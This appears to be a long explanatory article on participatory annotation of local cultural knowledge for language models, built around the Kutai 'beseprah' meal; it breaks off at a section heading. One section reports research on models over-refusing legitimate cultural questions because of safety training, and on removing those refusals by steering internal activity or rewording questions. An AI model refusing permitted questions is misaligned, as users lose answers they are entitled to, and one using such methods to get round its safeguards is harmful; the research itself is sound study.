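# Participatory annotation of local cultural knowledge for large language models

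## What local cultural knowledge is and how annotation supplies it

Local cultural knowledge is what members of a community know, and outsiders often do not, about its customs, its rules of conduct and the meanings of both. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn only part of this knowledge from the text they train on. Participatory annotation is one way to supply the rest. Community members annotate by writing, correcting and rating material for a model. The annotation is participatory because they also influence the choice of questions and what happens to the answers.

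*Culture Cartography* (Ziems, Held et al., 2025) collected knowledge of this kind from people in Nigeria and Indonesia and then tested whether seven models could produce it. Each model could list a hundred answers to a question. DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, performed best, but its answers left out some of the knowledge, including *baseprah*, a communal meal in Borneo at which people of different social status eat together. The test did not show whether R1 would have recognised the name if asked about it directly.

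The custom is publicly documented. *The Meaning of Beseprah (Bekerobok)* (Wijaya, Armella and colleagues, 2025) describes what is almost certainly the same meal among the Kutai people of East Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo, though Ziems and colleagues spell it differently and name no ethnic group. Disdikbud Kukar (2025), the education and culture office of the Kutai Kartanegara district, describes the meal of 25 September 2025, when thousands of people sat cross-legged along a street in the town of Tenggarong with the Sultan and the head of the district. Wijaya and colleagues also cite Indonesian-language web pages about the custom from 2023, well before R1 came out, but the model still did not produce it.

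### Facts, norms and meanings

Some knowledge about *beseprah* is factual. The hosts lay the food on a *seprah*, a long, usually white cloth, and the diners sit around its edge. Other knowledge concerns norms, the rules of conduct that community members expect each other to follow. Elders and respected guests eat first, and at the Erau festival in Kutai Kartanegara the Sultan begins before anyone else. A third kind of knowledge concerns what the meal means to the diners. One participant told Wijaya and colleagues that "no one sits higher or lower, only togetherness".

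It matters which of these a model has. A visitor who knows only that the meal stands for equality might reasonably but wrongly conclude that anyone may start eating.

*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) makes finer distinctions, separating concepts, knowledge, values, norms and artifacts such as poems, and adding elements of language (dialect, formality) and of social life (the relationship between speakers, the setting). The coarser split is enough for understanding annotation, because it reflects how easily an annotator can write something down. An annotator can record a fact as a question and answer, and can record a norm the same way if the answer includes who must follow it, towards whom, and on what occasion.

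Annotation is a workable way to record local culture, but it suits facts and norms better than meanings. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, draw on sociolinguistics to argue that people make culture as they interact, so any written account of it is partial. In their example, calling a fizzy drink "pop" marks an American as a Midwesterner. Once people know this, the association itself becomes part of the culture, and people can use it in new ways. An entry of the form "in group X, people accept Y" records the association but little of what people do with it. Ziems and colleagues concede that culture is broader than factual knowledge and that their own question-and-answer format is restrictive.

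### Why a national label hides variation

Most datasets for teaching or testing models about culture need to identify whose culture an entry describes, and the easy choice is a country. Zhou and colleagues examined 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture. In 28% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

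Ziems and colleagues, citing reference works from 2008 and 2015, report that Nigeria has more than 500 indigenous languages and Indonesia more than 600 ethnic groups. The label "Indonesian" covers several traditions of communal meals. Javanese communities hold the *slametan*, West Sumatra has *makan bajamba*, Bali has *megibung*, and the Kutai have *beseprah*. If a model answers "slametan" to a question about communal meals in Indonesia, the answer is correct for the country but doesn't help a Kutai user in Tenggarong. A test with only national labels would still give that answer full marks.

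A national label can also make a custom seem more widespread than it is. In the training video for their annotators, Ziems and colleagues show a model's claim that Indonesians of various cultures commonly refuse a gift once or twice before accepting it. The narrator corrects this, explaining that the custom is Chinese Indonesian. Similarly, Liu and colleagues note that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so the question "is it sweet or salty in China?" has no good answer.

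Defining a culture by ethnic group helps, but customs can still vary within a group, as Wijaya and colleagues found among the Kutai. In Melak, residents spread tarpaulins on the road and the event opens with officials' speeches. In Kutai Kartanegara, people first give part of their harvest to the Sultan, who signals them to eat with a *kentongan*, a wooden or bamboo instrument. In Muara Pahu, some groups object to parts of the ritual on spiritual grounds. Language is also an unreliable boundary. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns against matching one language to one culture, because dialect, register and the mixing of languages vary among speakers of the same language.

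A common compromise is the ethnolinguistic group, a community that shares ancestry or identity and a language or dialect, such as the Minangkabau of West Sumatra or the Igbo of Nigeria. Even this label can be too broad, since an annotator from Melak can vouch for Melak better than for all Kutai. It is sensible to record the narrowest group and place that the annotator is sure of, because a project can merge narrow labels later but cannot split broad ones.

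### How a model acquires knowledge, and how researchers test it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until they capture the patterns in those examples. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, which could be a few thousand answers from annotators.

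Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, to train the model to favour answers like the better one. For example, an annotator's specific account of who eats first at *beseprah* might be marked as better than a vague sentence about Indonesian hospitality. Retrieval does not change the model's weights. Instead, when a user asks a question, software looks up stored text and passes it to the model along with the question.

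Researchers test whether annotation has worked with a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. Benchmark scores are misleading when the questions have leaked into the training data, a problem called contamination. The answers can be graded by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. This is useful because a model may describe the right custom in very different words from the annotator's. However, the judge can be wrong about the same cultures as the model it grades.

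### Knowledge that matters and that the model lacks

Asking people takes time and money, so a project has to choose what to ask about. Ziems and colleagues say the knowledge should be both salient, meaning that it matters to members of the community, and unknown to the model. *Baseprah* met both conditions, at least for R1.

Either condition can hold without the other. In the study's example, a model proposes a question about Christmas gift customs in Indonesia because it has low confidence in its answers. The question may well expose a gap in the model, but the annotator is a Javanese Muslim and it is not about her life. She changes it to ask about Javanese gifts at Idul Fitri, the feast at the end of Ramadan, which is a salient subject for her. The model then suggests that elders give children envelopes containing small sums in new banknotes, and that families and neighbours exchange hampers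 of food. If those suggestions are right, repeating them adds nothing, so the annotator has to go further into the subject and add something the model has not suggested.

Salience depends on who is answering. The Christmas question might be the right one to ask a Christian community elsewhere in Indonesia. The other condition depends on the model and its date. R1 is almost two years old, and its failure on *baseprah* is weak evidence of what a current model can produce, so a project has to test for the gap again in the model it means to improve.

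Projects often choose topics that existing sources cover poorly and hope that those topics also matter to the community. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (2025) asked members of communities in nine countries about food, clothing and festivals, and obtained roughly 200 items per topic that the project's earlier collection from the web and from models had missed. This is good evidence that people can supply what the other sources lack. But the researchers picked the three topics because structured databases held little about them, and contributors who could choose which dishes to name had no way to say that dishes were unimportant.

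### What makes annotation participatory

*CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of 320 papers that present cultural datasets, groups the methods for making them into four categories: getting data from people, adapting existing language data, building on cultural research and its frameworks, and generating synthetic data with models. Annotation is the main way of getting data from people, who may be crowdworkers, native speakers or specialists such as historians. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) counts a project as participatory only if it has a documented mechanism by which the people it affects can influence decisions, so involving annotators is not enough by itself, and passive data collection does not count.

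Influence comes in degrees. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish four modes of participation in the design of AI systems, and the scale carries over to annotation without much strain:

| Mode | In AI design generally | In annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | People state preferences among things the designers have fixed | Members answer or rate set questions |
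| Include | People deliberate about options the designers have defined | Members discuss draft questions and get some of them changed |
| Collaborate | People create candidate designs with the designers | Members propose topics and questions as well as answers |
| Own | People shape the process and decide its outcome | Members decide what to collect, who may use it, and whether to collect anything |

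Ziems and colleagues let annotators rewrite the questions freely, which is roughly the level of collaboration, but the researchers made the decisions about the tool and the release of the data. A single project can therefore involve different levels of participation for different decisions.

Projects tend to fall near the top of the table, where members have the least power. Delgado and colleagues coded 80 papers that described their approach as participatory. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of them. Only eight projects involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose, and of the 68 that elicited preferences or values, 57 did so only once. These papers cover many kinds of AI design, from social robots to welfare services, so the figures are not specific to cultural annotation. Mushkani maps 131 projects, with known start years from 2006 to 2026, and finds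 participation mostly in framing the problem, evaluation and governance. It is less common in model development and training, the stages that use annotated data. Mushkani's searches were mainly in English and German and will have missed projects elsewhere. For languages with little data, *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes the worst form of this imbalance, in which communities do intensive annotation work without matching recognition or pay, and without a say over the resulting models.

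*Vavanagi* (2026), at the other end, is a community-run platform for documenting the Hula language of Papua New Guinea. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) describes what community authority over speech data could include. Communities would define what counts as correct before anyone labels the data, and could withdraw their recordings afterwards. They could also decide, for reasons of cultural protocol or privacy, that a system should not recognise certain speech at all, so some gaps in a model would be intentional.

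Delgado and colleagues separate two motives for moving up the scale. Participation may produce better results, and it may be owed to the people concerned. The evidence bears mainly on the first. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* finds that performance and the diagnostic value of tests tend to improve when native speakers or other local people supervise the work. This supports having local people in the project, but it does not show that giving them authority over it improves the data further, which is harder to test. Exercising authority also takes time. One researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed objected that participants who joined in every decision would have no time for the rest of their lives. Delgado and colleagues do not hold that every project should aim for ownership.

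### Who is harmed when the knowledge is missing

The harm falls first on users who ask about their own lives and get an answer based on someone else's customs. Someone who knows the custom will spot the mistake, but a young person who grew up in Jakarta and is about to marry into a Kutai or Minangkabau family may not. Ziems and colleagues list further harms from earlier research, including less useful assistants, stereotyped output and breaches of social norms, though they did not measure these themselves. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) gives a reason to expect the harms to be uneven: English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them.

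Outsiders are poorly placed to see the errors. For *TALES* (2025), researchers had six models write 540 stories and asked 108 people to mark the cultural misrepresentations in them, choosing people who had lived in the cultures concerned and spoke the languages. Annotation to fill the gaps needs the same people, and the work runs in this order:

1. Find out why the model gets a local norm wrong, because a model that lacks the knowledge needs a different remedy from one that has it and fails to use it.
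2. Check what existing texts can supply.
3. Choose the groups and recruit annotators from them.
4. Agree with the annotators on consent, pay and ownership.
5. Ask, through questionnaires, expert authors or workshops, or with a tool like that of Ziems and colleagues, in which annotator and model both propose questions.
6. Combine the answers, and decide what to do where members disagree.
7. Put the answers to use in a model by fine-tuning, preference tuning or retrieval.
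8. Test whether the gap has closed.

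## Finding out why a model gets local norms wrong

R1's failure to produce *beseprah* has several possible explanations. The training text may have contained too little about the meal for the model to learn it. The model may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it in the language of the question. Developers also train models to avoid certain subjects, which can block correct answers. This is unlikely for a shared meal but more likely for a norm about marriage or religion. Or the model may have learned the custom and inferred that the user is Kutai, yet still answered as if the user could be anyone.

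New facts from annotators help when the model never learned the custom, but they help much less in the other cases, where a project would be paying people to write down what the model has already learned. Most research on these causes compares whole countries, so it explains how each cause works but not how often each one produces errors about a group as small as the Kutai.

### Knowledge that was rare in the training text

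To trace a gap to the training text, researchers have to search it, and most developers do not publish their training text. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by applying their method, MEMOED, to OLMo-7B, a small open model whose training corpus anyone can search.

Li and colleagues began by having the model complete sentences about what a neighbour from a named culture was probably eating or wearing. For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing. Another model then picked out the foods and garments, which the researchers call symbols. The completions included 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments.

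The next step was to find out whether the corpus linked each symbol to the culture. For biryani and India, say, they retrieved the documents that mention biryani and counted those that could have taught the model the link. A document counted if both names appeared within 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of each other, the most the model can read at once, and if India came up at least as often as all other cultures together. If India came up less than that, but at least half as often as the others, the document counted only when the two names were no more than two sentences apart. This gave a contribution score:

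contribution score = documents linking the symbol to the culture ÷ all documents mentioning the symbol

Li and colleagues calculated the symbol's score for every culture for which the model had produced it, then converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the symbol's average. They classed the symbol as memorised for a culture if the z-score was 2.6 or above. Biryani met this threshold for India, but roast turkey did not meet it for any culture. Z-scores are unstable in small groups, so if the model had produced a symbol for five or fewer cultures, they took the top-scoring culture instead, provided its score exceeded 1/110.

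By this test, 46% of the food symbols and 26% of the clothing symbols came from memorised associations. These figures overstate how often the model used such associations, because they count each symbol once however rarely it appears. Memorised symbols made up only 4.12% of the food responses and 0.76% of the clothing responses. Generic symbols such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, which the model produced for at least half of the 110 cultures, made up 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses.

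Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised symbols, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing (1 would mean identical rankings). For 65 of the 110 cultures, the model had no memorised garment. It sometimes named a garment from a better-documented culture instead, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour.

This is good evidence that rarity matters, but the method measures only what a model writes, not all it has learned. Nearly all the generic garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorised ones. The model may therefore never have learned a garment that is missing from 300 completions, or it may know the garment but nearly always write "shirt" instead. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a second OLMo release but tested no other family of models, and OLMo-7B is now old and weak.

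*CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) later supported part of this account. It trained decoders to turn the activity in each layer of three small open models into sentences. When one model answered a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the decoded sentences mentioned Japan in layers 10 to 14 and Korea only from layer 18. Less-represented cultures tended to emerge in later layers, and the models more often passed through a neighbouring culture, a wider region or a default culture first. This seems similar to the borrowing in the kimono example, but it happens inside the model.

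*Common to Whom?* (2026) is closer to the problem of local norms because it tests regional customs within India. Models scored between 49.5% and 52.6%. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% over-explained, elaborating on what seemed to be a generic account of Indian custom. We would expect this if regional detail was rare in the training text, though the researchers inferred that explanation from the answers, not from the text itself.

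A model can still get a fact wrong even if the fact was in its training text. *SDUs DAISY* (2026) found that models generally did badly on questions about Danish culture, although their training data very probably included the Danish Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, yet failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Reasoning before answering cut that share to 11–12%.

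These were general facts, and there is no reason to assume that a Kutai custom would reach 95%. But the result makes it more likely that a large model has stored such a custom. Indonesian web pages about *beseprah* existed before R1 did, so R1 may have stored something about the meal. Recall was also worse for less popular facts and depended on the direction of the question. A model might describe *beseprah* when given the name but fail to give the name when asked what the Kutai eat together.

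### Knowledge that is hard to reach in the language of the question

Models often get higher raw scores on questions about a local culture in English than in the local language, because they are better at English. This happens even though one might expect a model to know more about Nepali customs, for example, when asked in Nepali. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate skill in a language from access to knowledge through it, using 13 languages and about 80 models.

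They had two sets of multiple-choice questions, one general and one about local culture, and put both to the models in English and in the local language. They could not simply compare percentages, since one set might be harder than the other. Instead they used the Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty together:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

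They assumed that a question is equally difficult in both languages, so any change in the score shows up as a change in ability. The comparison then takes three steps:

- GlobalGap = ability on general questions in the local language − ability on general questions in English
- LocalGap = ability on cultural questions in the local language − ability on cultural questions in English
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

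GlobalGap is meant to measure how much worse a model performs when it works in a language it handles less well. Subtracting it should leave whatever the local language adds on cultural questions specifically.

For Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the fewest resources in the study, the average GlobalGap was −1.22 and the average LocalGap was −0.27. The KnowledgeGap is therefore −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. If a model answers a question correctly 75% of the time in English, a loss of 1.22 would lower that to 47%, while a loss of 0.27 would lower it only to 70%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to cultural knowledge being easier to reach in the local language.

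The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. But the LocalGap was negative for Telugu and Nepali, which means that on average these models did slightly better on the cultural questions in English. The advantage of the local language is an estimate of what would appear if the models were better at that language. Four closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are good enough at most of the languages for the advantage to appear directly, and they answered most cultural questions better in the local language.

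The subtraction depends on an assumption that is hard to defend: that weak Telugu costs a model as much on cultural questions as on general ones. The general questions reached Telugu by translation. The cultural questions began in Telugu, and Zhang and colleagues had a model translate them into English. Suppose that working in Telugu costs *p*, that reading a translation instead of an original costs *t*, and that the true advantage of the local language is *k*. Then:

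- GlobalGap = −*p* − *t*, because the Telugu version is the translation
- LocalGap = −*p* + *t* + *k*, because the English version is the translation
- KnowledgeGap = *k* + 2*t*

The loss from translation counts twice, both times in favour of the hypothesis. If *t* were about 0.48, counting it twice would account for the whole 0.95, and the true advantage would be zero.

To guard against bad translations, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the English versions of the cultural questions and kept only those with the top rating. But even a perfect translation would not correct for the model having seen the original exam question during training. The general questions also come from an academic benchmark, and their technical vocabulary may be harder for a model in Telugu than the vocabulary of a question about a festival. General questions first written in Telugu would help resolve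 this, because they would be translated in the opposite direction.

The questions also limit the finding. There were only 129 cultural questions for Telugu and 230 for Nepali, compared with 2,058 general ones. Many came from local exams, which are more likely to cover history or law than customs such as who eats first. The test was also multiple-choice, so a model only had to recognise the answer. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a shared competition on everyday cultural knowledge, notes that one team's results changed with the order of the options. The direction of the finding is therefore plausible, but 0.95 is probably too high, and a model that picks the right option in Nepali may not be able to write the answer unprompted.

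If language is the obstacle, the obvious remedy is more training in the language rather than a list of customs. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all had a positive LocalGap. Their KnowledgeGap was higher than that of general models for Greek and Polish, but slightly lower for Persian and Arabic. Language training may also add cultural knowledge, but a project cannot rely on it to do so.

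### Answers that safety training holds back

After pretraining, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this can make the models refuse legitimate questions about religion, gender or sexuality too. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that refuses such a question could still answer it well.

Researchers asked 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with those of people in each country. A score of 1 meant the model's answer matched the national average, and 0 meant it was as far away as the scale allowed. Of the 864 questions, 29 were on subjects that safety training commonly targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality.

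A refusal contains no answer to score, so Zahraei and colleagues calculated the answer implied by the probabilities that the model gave to each option as it began to refuse. On the 29 sensitive questions, these implied answers scored 0.718, against 0.690 for the answers that models gave. The researchers call this the alignment veto, meaning that training blocks the answer but leaves the knowledge in place. Fully trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones.

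OLMo-3 32B's developers released a version from each stage of training, which makes it possible to see when refusals increased. The model refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after preference tuning and 35.7% after reinforcement learning, the last stage. Over the same stages, the score of the answers it did give rose from 0.599 to 0.667, which suggests that training did not erase the knowledge.

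Zahraei and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of 20 test items when they removed one direction from this activity, and all 20 when they added it. In a version of Tulu 3 8B, they paired questions that the model answered about one country but refused about another. Copying internal activity from the answered question into the refused one turned the refusal into an answer in 42 of 48 pairs.

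That is strong evidence that refusals can sit on top of a usable answer. The evidence that the hidden answer contains local knowledge is much weaker:

- The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.
- On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the average difference disappears.
- The hidden answers fitted the country in the question only slightly better than they fitted other countries, so a model that refuses a question about Tunisia may be holding back little more than a regional average.

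The problem is not inevitable either. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones and had the most accurate answers on them.

How the 29 questions were grouped is more useful for annotation than the averages. Models often refused to answer 11 of them but were accurate when they did answer. They readily answered another nine, mostly about gender equality, but got them wrong, so those topics need new data. They did well on the other nine. A project on food or festivals can probably ignore the effects of safety training, but one on courtship, faith or inheritance should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because adding facts will not stop a model from refusing.

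### Facts that the model has but does not use

A model can also know a convention, recognise that it applies to the user and still not follow it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with units of measurement, where a country's convention is rarely in dispute.

Miao and colleagues' dataset has 4,992 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, covering ten countries. Each ends with a question about an image, such as the temperature on a thermometer. Each conversation contains either no clue to the user's country, one or two indirect clues (buying from Fnac.com, a French phone number), or a plain statement such as "I am from France". The researchers asked the models to name the user's country and, as a separate task, to answer the question. They told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background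 and graded only the unit, so 40 °C and 35 °C were equally good answers for a French user.

With one clue, the best models from each family named the country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost perfect. Their accuracy at choosing units started at 30–60%, since a model can guess from the image, and improved much more slowly as clues were added. Telling the models the country narrowed the gap for every family except Llama. On the same task with two clues, people who had lived in the countries chose the expected unit 91% of the time.

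The models did much better when they reasoned before answering, and best when the instructions told them to work out the user's background first. With those instructions, the best models chose units at least as accurately as they named countries, but the smaller models still did not. Many current models reason by default, so the problem is probably milder in everyday use than in the direct answers that Miao and colleagues tested first.

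Units are a clean test because nobody doubts that the models know them. For the same reason, the study cannot show how often a model fails to use rarer knowledge that it has, such as who eats first at *beseprah*. It does establish that a wrong answer to a user is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. Before collecting anything, a project should test whether a one-sentence instruction solves the problem.

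### A diagnostic procedure

The test needs a few dozen questions that community members have already answered, since without their answers nobody can tell whether a fluent response is also a good one. The project should test the model it means to improve, with web search off, and ask each question several times because answers vary from run to run.

One test is to ask about the norm in more than one language. For a Kutai custom, this means Indonesian and English, and Kutai if the model can manage it. A few general questions of similar length, asked in the same languages, serve as a control. If the model does badly on those too, the language is at least part of the problem. When many groups share a language, asking in it can also hide the differences between them. The models that Zahraei and colleagues tested gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions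 when asked in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English.

Asking for many examples can reveal knowledge that a single answer misses, because one answer mostly shows what the model finds most likely. In a list of a hundred communal meals, *beseprah* may appear after *slametan*. Recall@K uses this idea by measuring the share of annotators' answers found among the first K on a model's list. When the same question is repeated, it helps to check both how often the answers fit the culture and how varied they are. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) found that the medium-sized model gave Haitian answers more consistently than the large one, but from a narrower set. The test is worth repeating after any training, because fine-tuning on cultural data can narrow the range of answers.

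If the custom does not appear in the model's answer, the next question should name it and ask what it is. Asking about an invented custom as well is a good control, because if the model confidently describes the invented one, a confident description of the real one does not show knowledge of it.

The question should **name the group explicitly**, moving from "a communal meal" to "a communal meal in Indonesia" to "a communal meal among the Kutai". *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did better when an English question named the culture than when a question in the local language left it out, but their answers were more uniform and more stereotyped. Someone from the community therefore has to check whether a changed answer is correct. In one of Miao and colleagues' tests, which asked what to call different times of day,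 a single cultural clue changed a model's answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, which is unlikely to reflect local knowledge of each one.

When the model refuses, it helps to ask what people in the group usually do or think, instead of asking the model to play a member. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, this wording reduced refusals on sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6%. It also clustered the answers more tightly around the average, so it is better for finding hidden knowledge than for learning how opinions differ.

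**The tester can supply the fact and ask again.** The new question should require the model to use the fact, since otherwise it can just repeat it. For instance, after telling the model that elders and honoured guests eat first, the tester could ask what a young visitor should do when the food is on the cloth and the oldest man has not yet started. The tester should paste in the fact rather than have the model search for it. In *MSQA* (2026), a test with questions written by native speakers, web search brought only limited and uneven gains, and such a result doesn't show whether the search failed or the model failed to use what it found.

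| Result | Likely cause | Whether to collect data |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English, wrong in the local language, and weak there on general questions too | Poor command of the language | Collect text in the language, not a list of customs |
| Right in the local language, wrong in English | Knowledge that the model reaches only through the local language | Little need for new facts; translating the model's local answers may be enough |
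| Missing from the first answer, but present in a long list or when the question gives the name | Commoner answers crowd it out | Few new facts; collect judgements of which answer is better |
| Refusal, then a good answer to a question about what people usually do | Safety training | No new facts; ask the community whether it wants the model to answer |
| Wrong until the question names the group | The model does not act on what it can infer about the user | No new facts; change the instructions first |
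| Wrong throughout, right once the tester supplies the fact | The model lacks the knowledge or cannot reach it | Yes |
| Wrong even with the fact in front of it | The model cannot apply the norm | Yes, but collect examples of the norm in use as well as the rule |

The causes can also combine. A model may have read very little about the Kutai and also handle their language badly, in which case fixing the language problem will show that it lacks the facts too. It makes sense to try the easiest remedies first, such as switching languages or adding a sentence of instruction, and to give annotators the questions the model still gets wrong.

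## Checking what existing texts can supply

Some of the questions that a model gets wrong already have answers in print. For *beseprah*, a project can take from a text the fact that the diners sit around a long cloth, and pay a Kutai annotator only to check it, not to explain it. Knowledge extraction collects such answers in bulk, building a cultural dataset from existing text, or from a model's own output, without asking the community questions.

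### Social media and Wikipedia

Two projects from 2024 showed how far extraction could go. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *CultureBank*, began with 720,000 English comments that people had posted on TikTok under hashtags such as "cultureshock". They processed the comments in five steps:

1. A small classifier, which they trained on 280 examples, discarded comments that had nothing to do with culture. About 400,000 remained.
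2. A language model turned each comment into a form with fields for the cultural group, the setting, who acts and towards whom. It filled in 82% of the fields correctly.
3. Software grouped similar forms together and dropped any group with fewer than five comments.
4. Another model summarised each group as a single entry, called a descriptor, with the share of commenters who agreed.
5. Filters and human reviewers removed offensive content and personal information.

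This produced 11,754 descriptors covering 730 cultural groups. An adapted version of the method produced another 11,236 from Reddit.

The researchers checked 200 of the TikTok descriptors and found that 84.5% contained something specific. They could trace 93.3%, meaning that a web search found enough related information. They chose this test because the checkers might not belong to the groups concerned, but it is weak because a real custom that nobody has written about would fail it and a popular misconception would pass.

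Many of the comments also come from outsiders. In one of the researchers' examples, a traveller leaves a tip in Japan and the owner returns it. According to the descriptor, customers in Japan customarily try to tip, although Japanese people consider this rude or unnecessary. This wrongly presents a tourist's mistake as a Japanese custom. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to post about what surprises them, so customs that surprise nobody are under-represented.

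The five-comment minimum filters out personal quirks, but also the customs of small groups. A Kutai custom would need five similar comments in English to be included. On Reddit, the forums with the most relevant comments included AskAnAmerican, AskEurope and the French and Dutch national forums.

Wikipedia is a cleaner source. Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *No Culture Left Behind*, downloaded each country's pages on subjects such as holidays, dining etiquette and marriage, then followed links up to two pages further. They also included versions in the country's main language, translated into English. Models picked out sentences that made general claims, rewrote them to make sense on their own, and recorded the region, ethnolinguistic group, religion, age, gender and marital status of the people concerned. One entry has the level of detail that local norms need, recording that married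 people in southern China give red envelopes at the New Year to unmarried people, mostly children.

The CultureAtlas dataset contains 127,000 sentences from 41,000 pages and covers 1,089 states or provinces and 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups. Human judges approved 93% of the finished sentences they checked, but the sample was small and the judges' backgrounds were in places such as the United States, China, Korea and India.

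Coverage is much thinner than the totals suggest. The United States has 42,400 sentences about specific regions, Indonesia has 6,400, and Syria and Jamaica have none. In the counts by ethnolinguistic group, the Igbo have 38 entries, fewer than the 70 for the Hittites, an ancient people of Anatolia. Notre, a little-known language of Benin, has 112, probably because the software matched its name to places called Notre-Dame. A group's name in such a dataset is therefore poor evidence that the dataset covers that group's customs.

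### Text in local languages

Later projects have made more use of text written in the countries themselves. *WikiOriginQA* (Haneda, Kishinami et al., 2026) compared when Wikipedia's language editions first had an article on the same subject, and treated the subject as Japanese if the Japanese article came first. The method is crude but fairly accurate. Of 108 questions generated this way, 96 concerned something from Japan. More than 800,000 subjects appeared first in Japanese and more than 300,000 in Ukrainian.

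GPT-5 answered only about 40% of the Japanese questions correctly, even after the researchers credited right answers that the automatic grader had rejected. Public text therefore contains much that a strong model from 2025 could not produce. However, most of the published examples are people, places and works rather than norms. The method also works worst for the languages that most need it, because where a Wikipedia edition is small, local subjects often have articles only in English or another major language, and the method misses them.

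Academic journals are a better source for local norms. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (Kartiyasa, Cao and Li, 2026) draws on 21,374 articles from 151 Indonesian journals. A model extracted the facts about Indonesian culture, which came to 7% of the original length. Other models then received relevant passages as they answered IndoCulture, a benchmark of 2,429 multiple-choice questions about eleven provinces. The best model scored 75.4% unaided, 79.3% with the journals, and 81.4% with the journals and Indonesian Wikipedia.

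Existing texts cut its error rate from 24.6% to 18.6%, or by about a quarter. Some of the questions it still got wrong may also have answers in print that the software failed to find. The journals added only 0.3 to 1.5 points to the score with Wikipedia alone. They were all in Indonesian or English, though the country has more than 700 languages.

The models had already been trained on Wikipedia articles, yet retrieving text from Indonesian Wikipedia raised the best model's score by about four points. If a project extracts text that was already in a model's training data, training on it again may add little, but retrieval can help the model use it.

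### A model as the source

Asking a model takes even less work. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for if-then statements about daily life in China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt. Because many customs, such as weddings, follow a series of steps, the model then added the steps between the two halves of a statement and continued the sequence. This produced 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the languages of the other four countries.

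Two native speakers for each country judged whether statements were correct and whether they were specific to the country:

| Country and language | Correct | Specific to the country |
|---|---|---|
| China, English | 86.9% | 80.8% |
| China, Chinese | 85.2% | 59.1% |
| Indonesia, English | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 70.7% | 42.1% |
| Egypt, English | 89.2% | 56.9% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 82.8% | 13.4% |

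Most of the statements were correct, but many were no use to a project on local norms because they would have been true almost anywhere.

Tonga and colleagues also gave the statements to twelve smaller models as they answered IndoCulture questions in English. Average scores rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points, depending on the format and language of the statements. On a similar benchmark for Arab countries, average scores changed by −1.5 to +0.4 points. By contrast, the Indonesian journals raised the IndoCulture scores of all seven models that Kartiyasa and colleagues tested, by 3.4 to 10.3 points. The two studies used different models and supplied different amounts of text, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that local publications, where they exist, are the better source.

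GPT-4o is now old, and a current model would probably produce more accurate and specific statements. But no model can supply information it lacks, so a model's output is most useful for improving a weaker model or as a list of things that annotators need not repeat.

### A model as a reader of ethnographies

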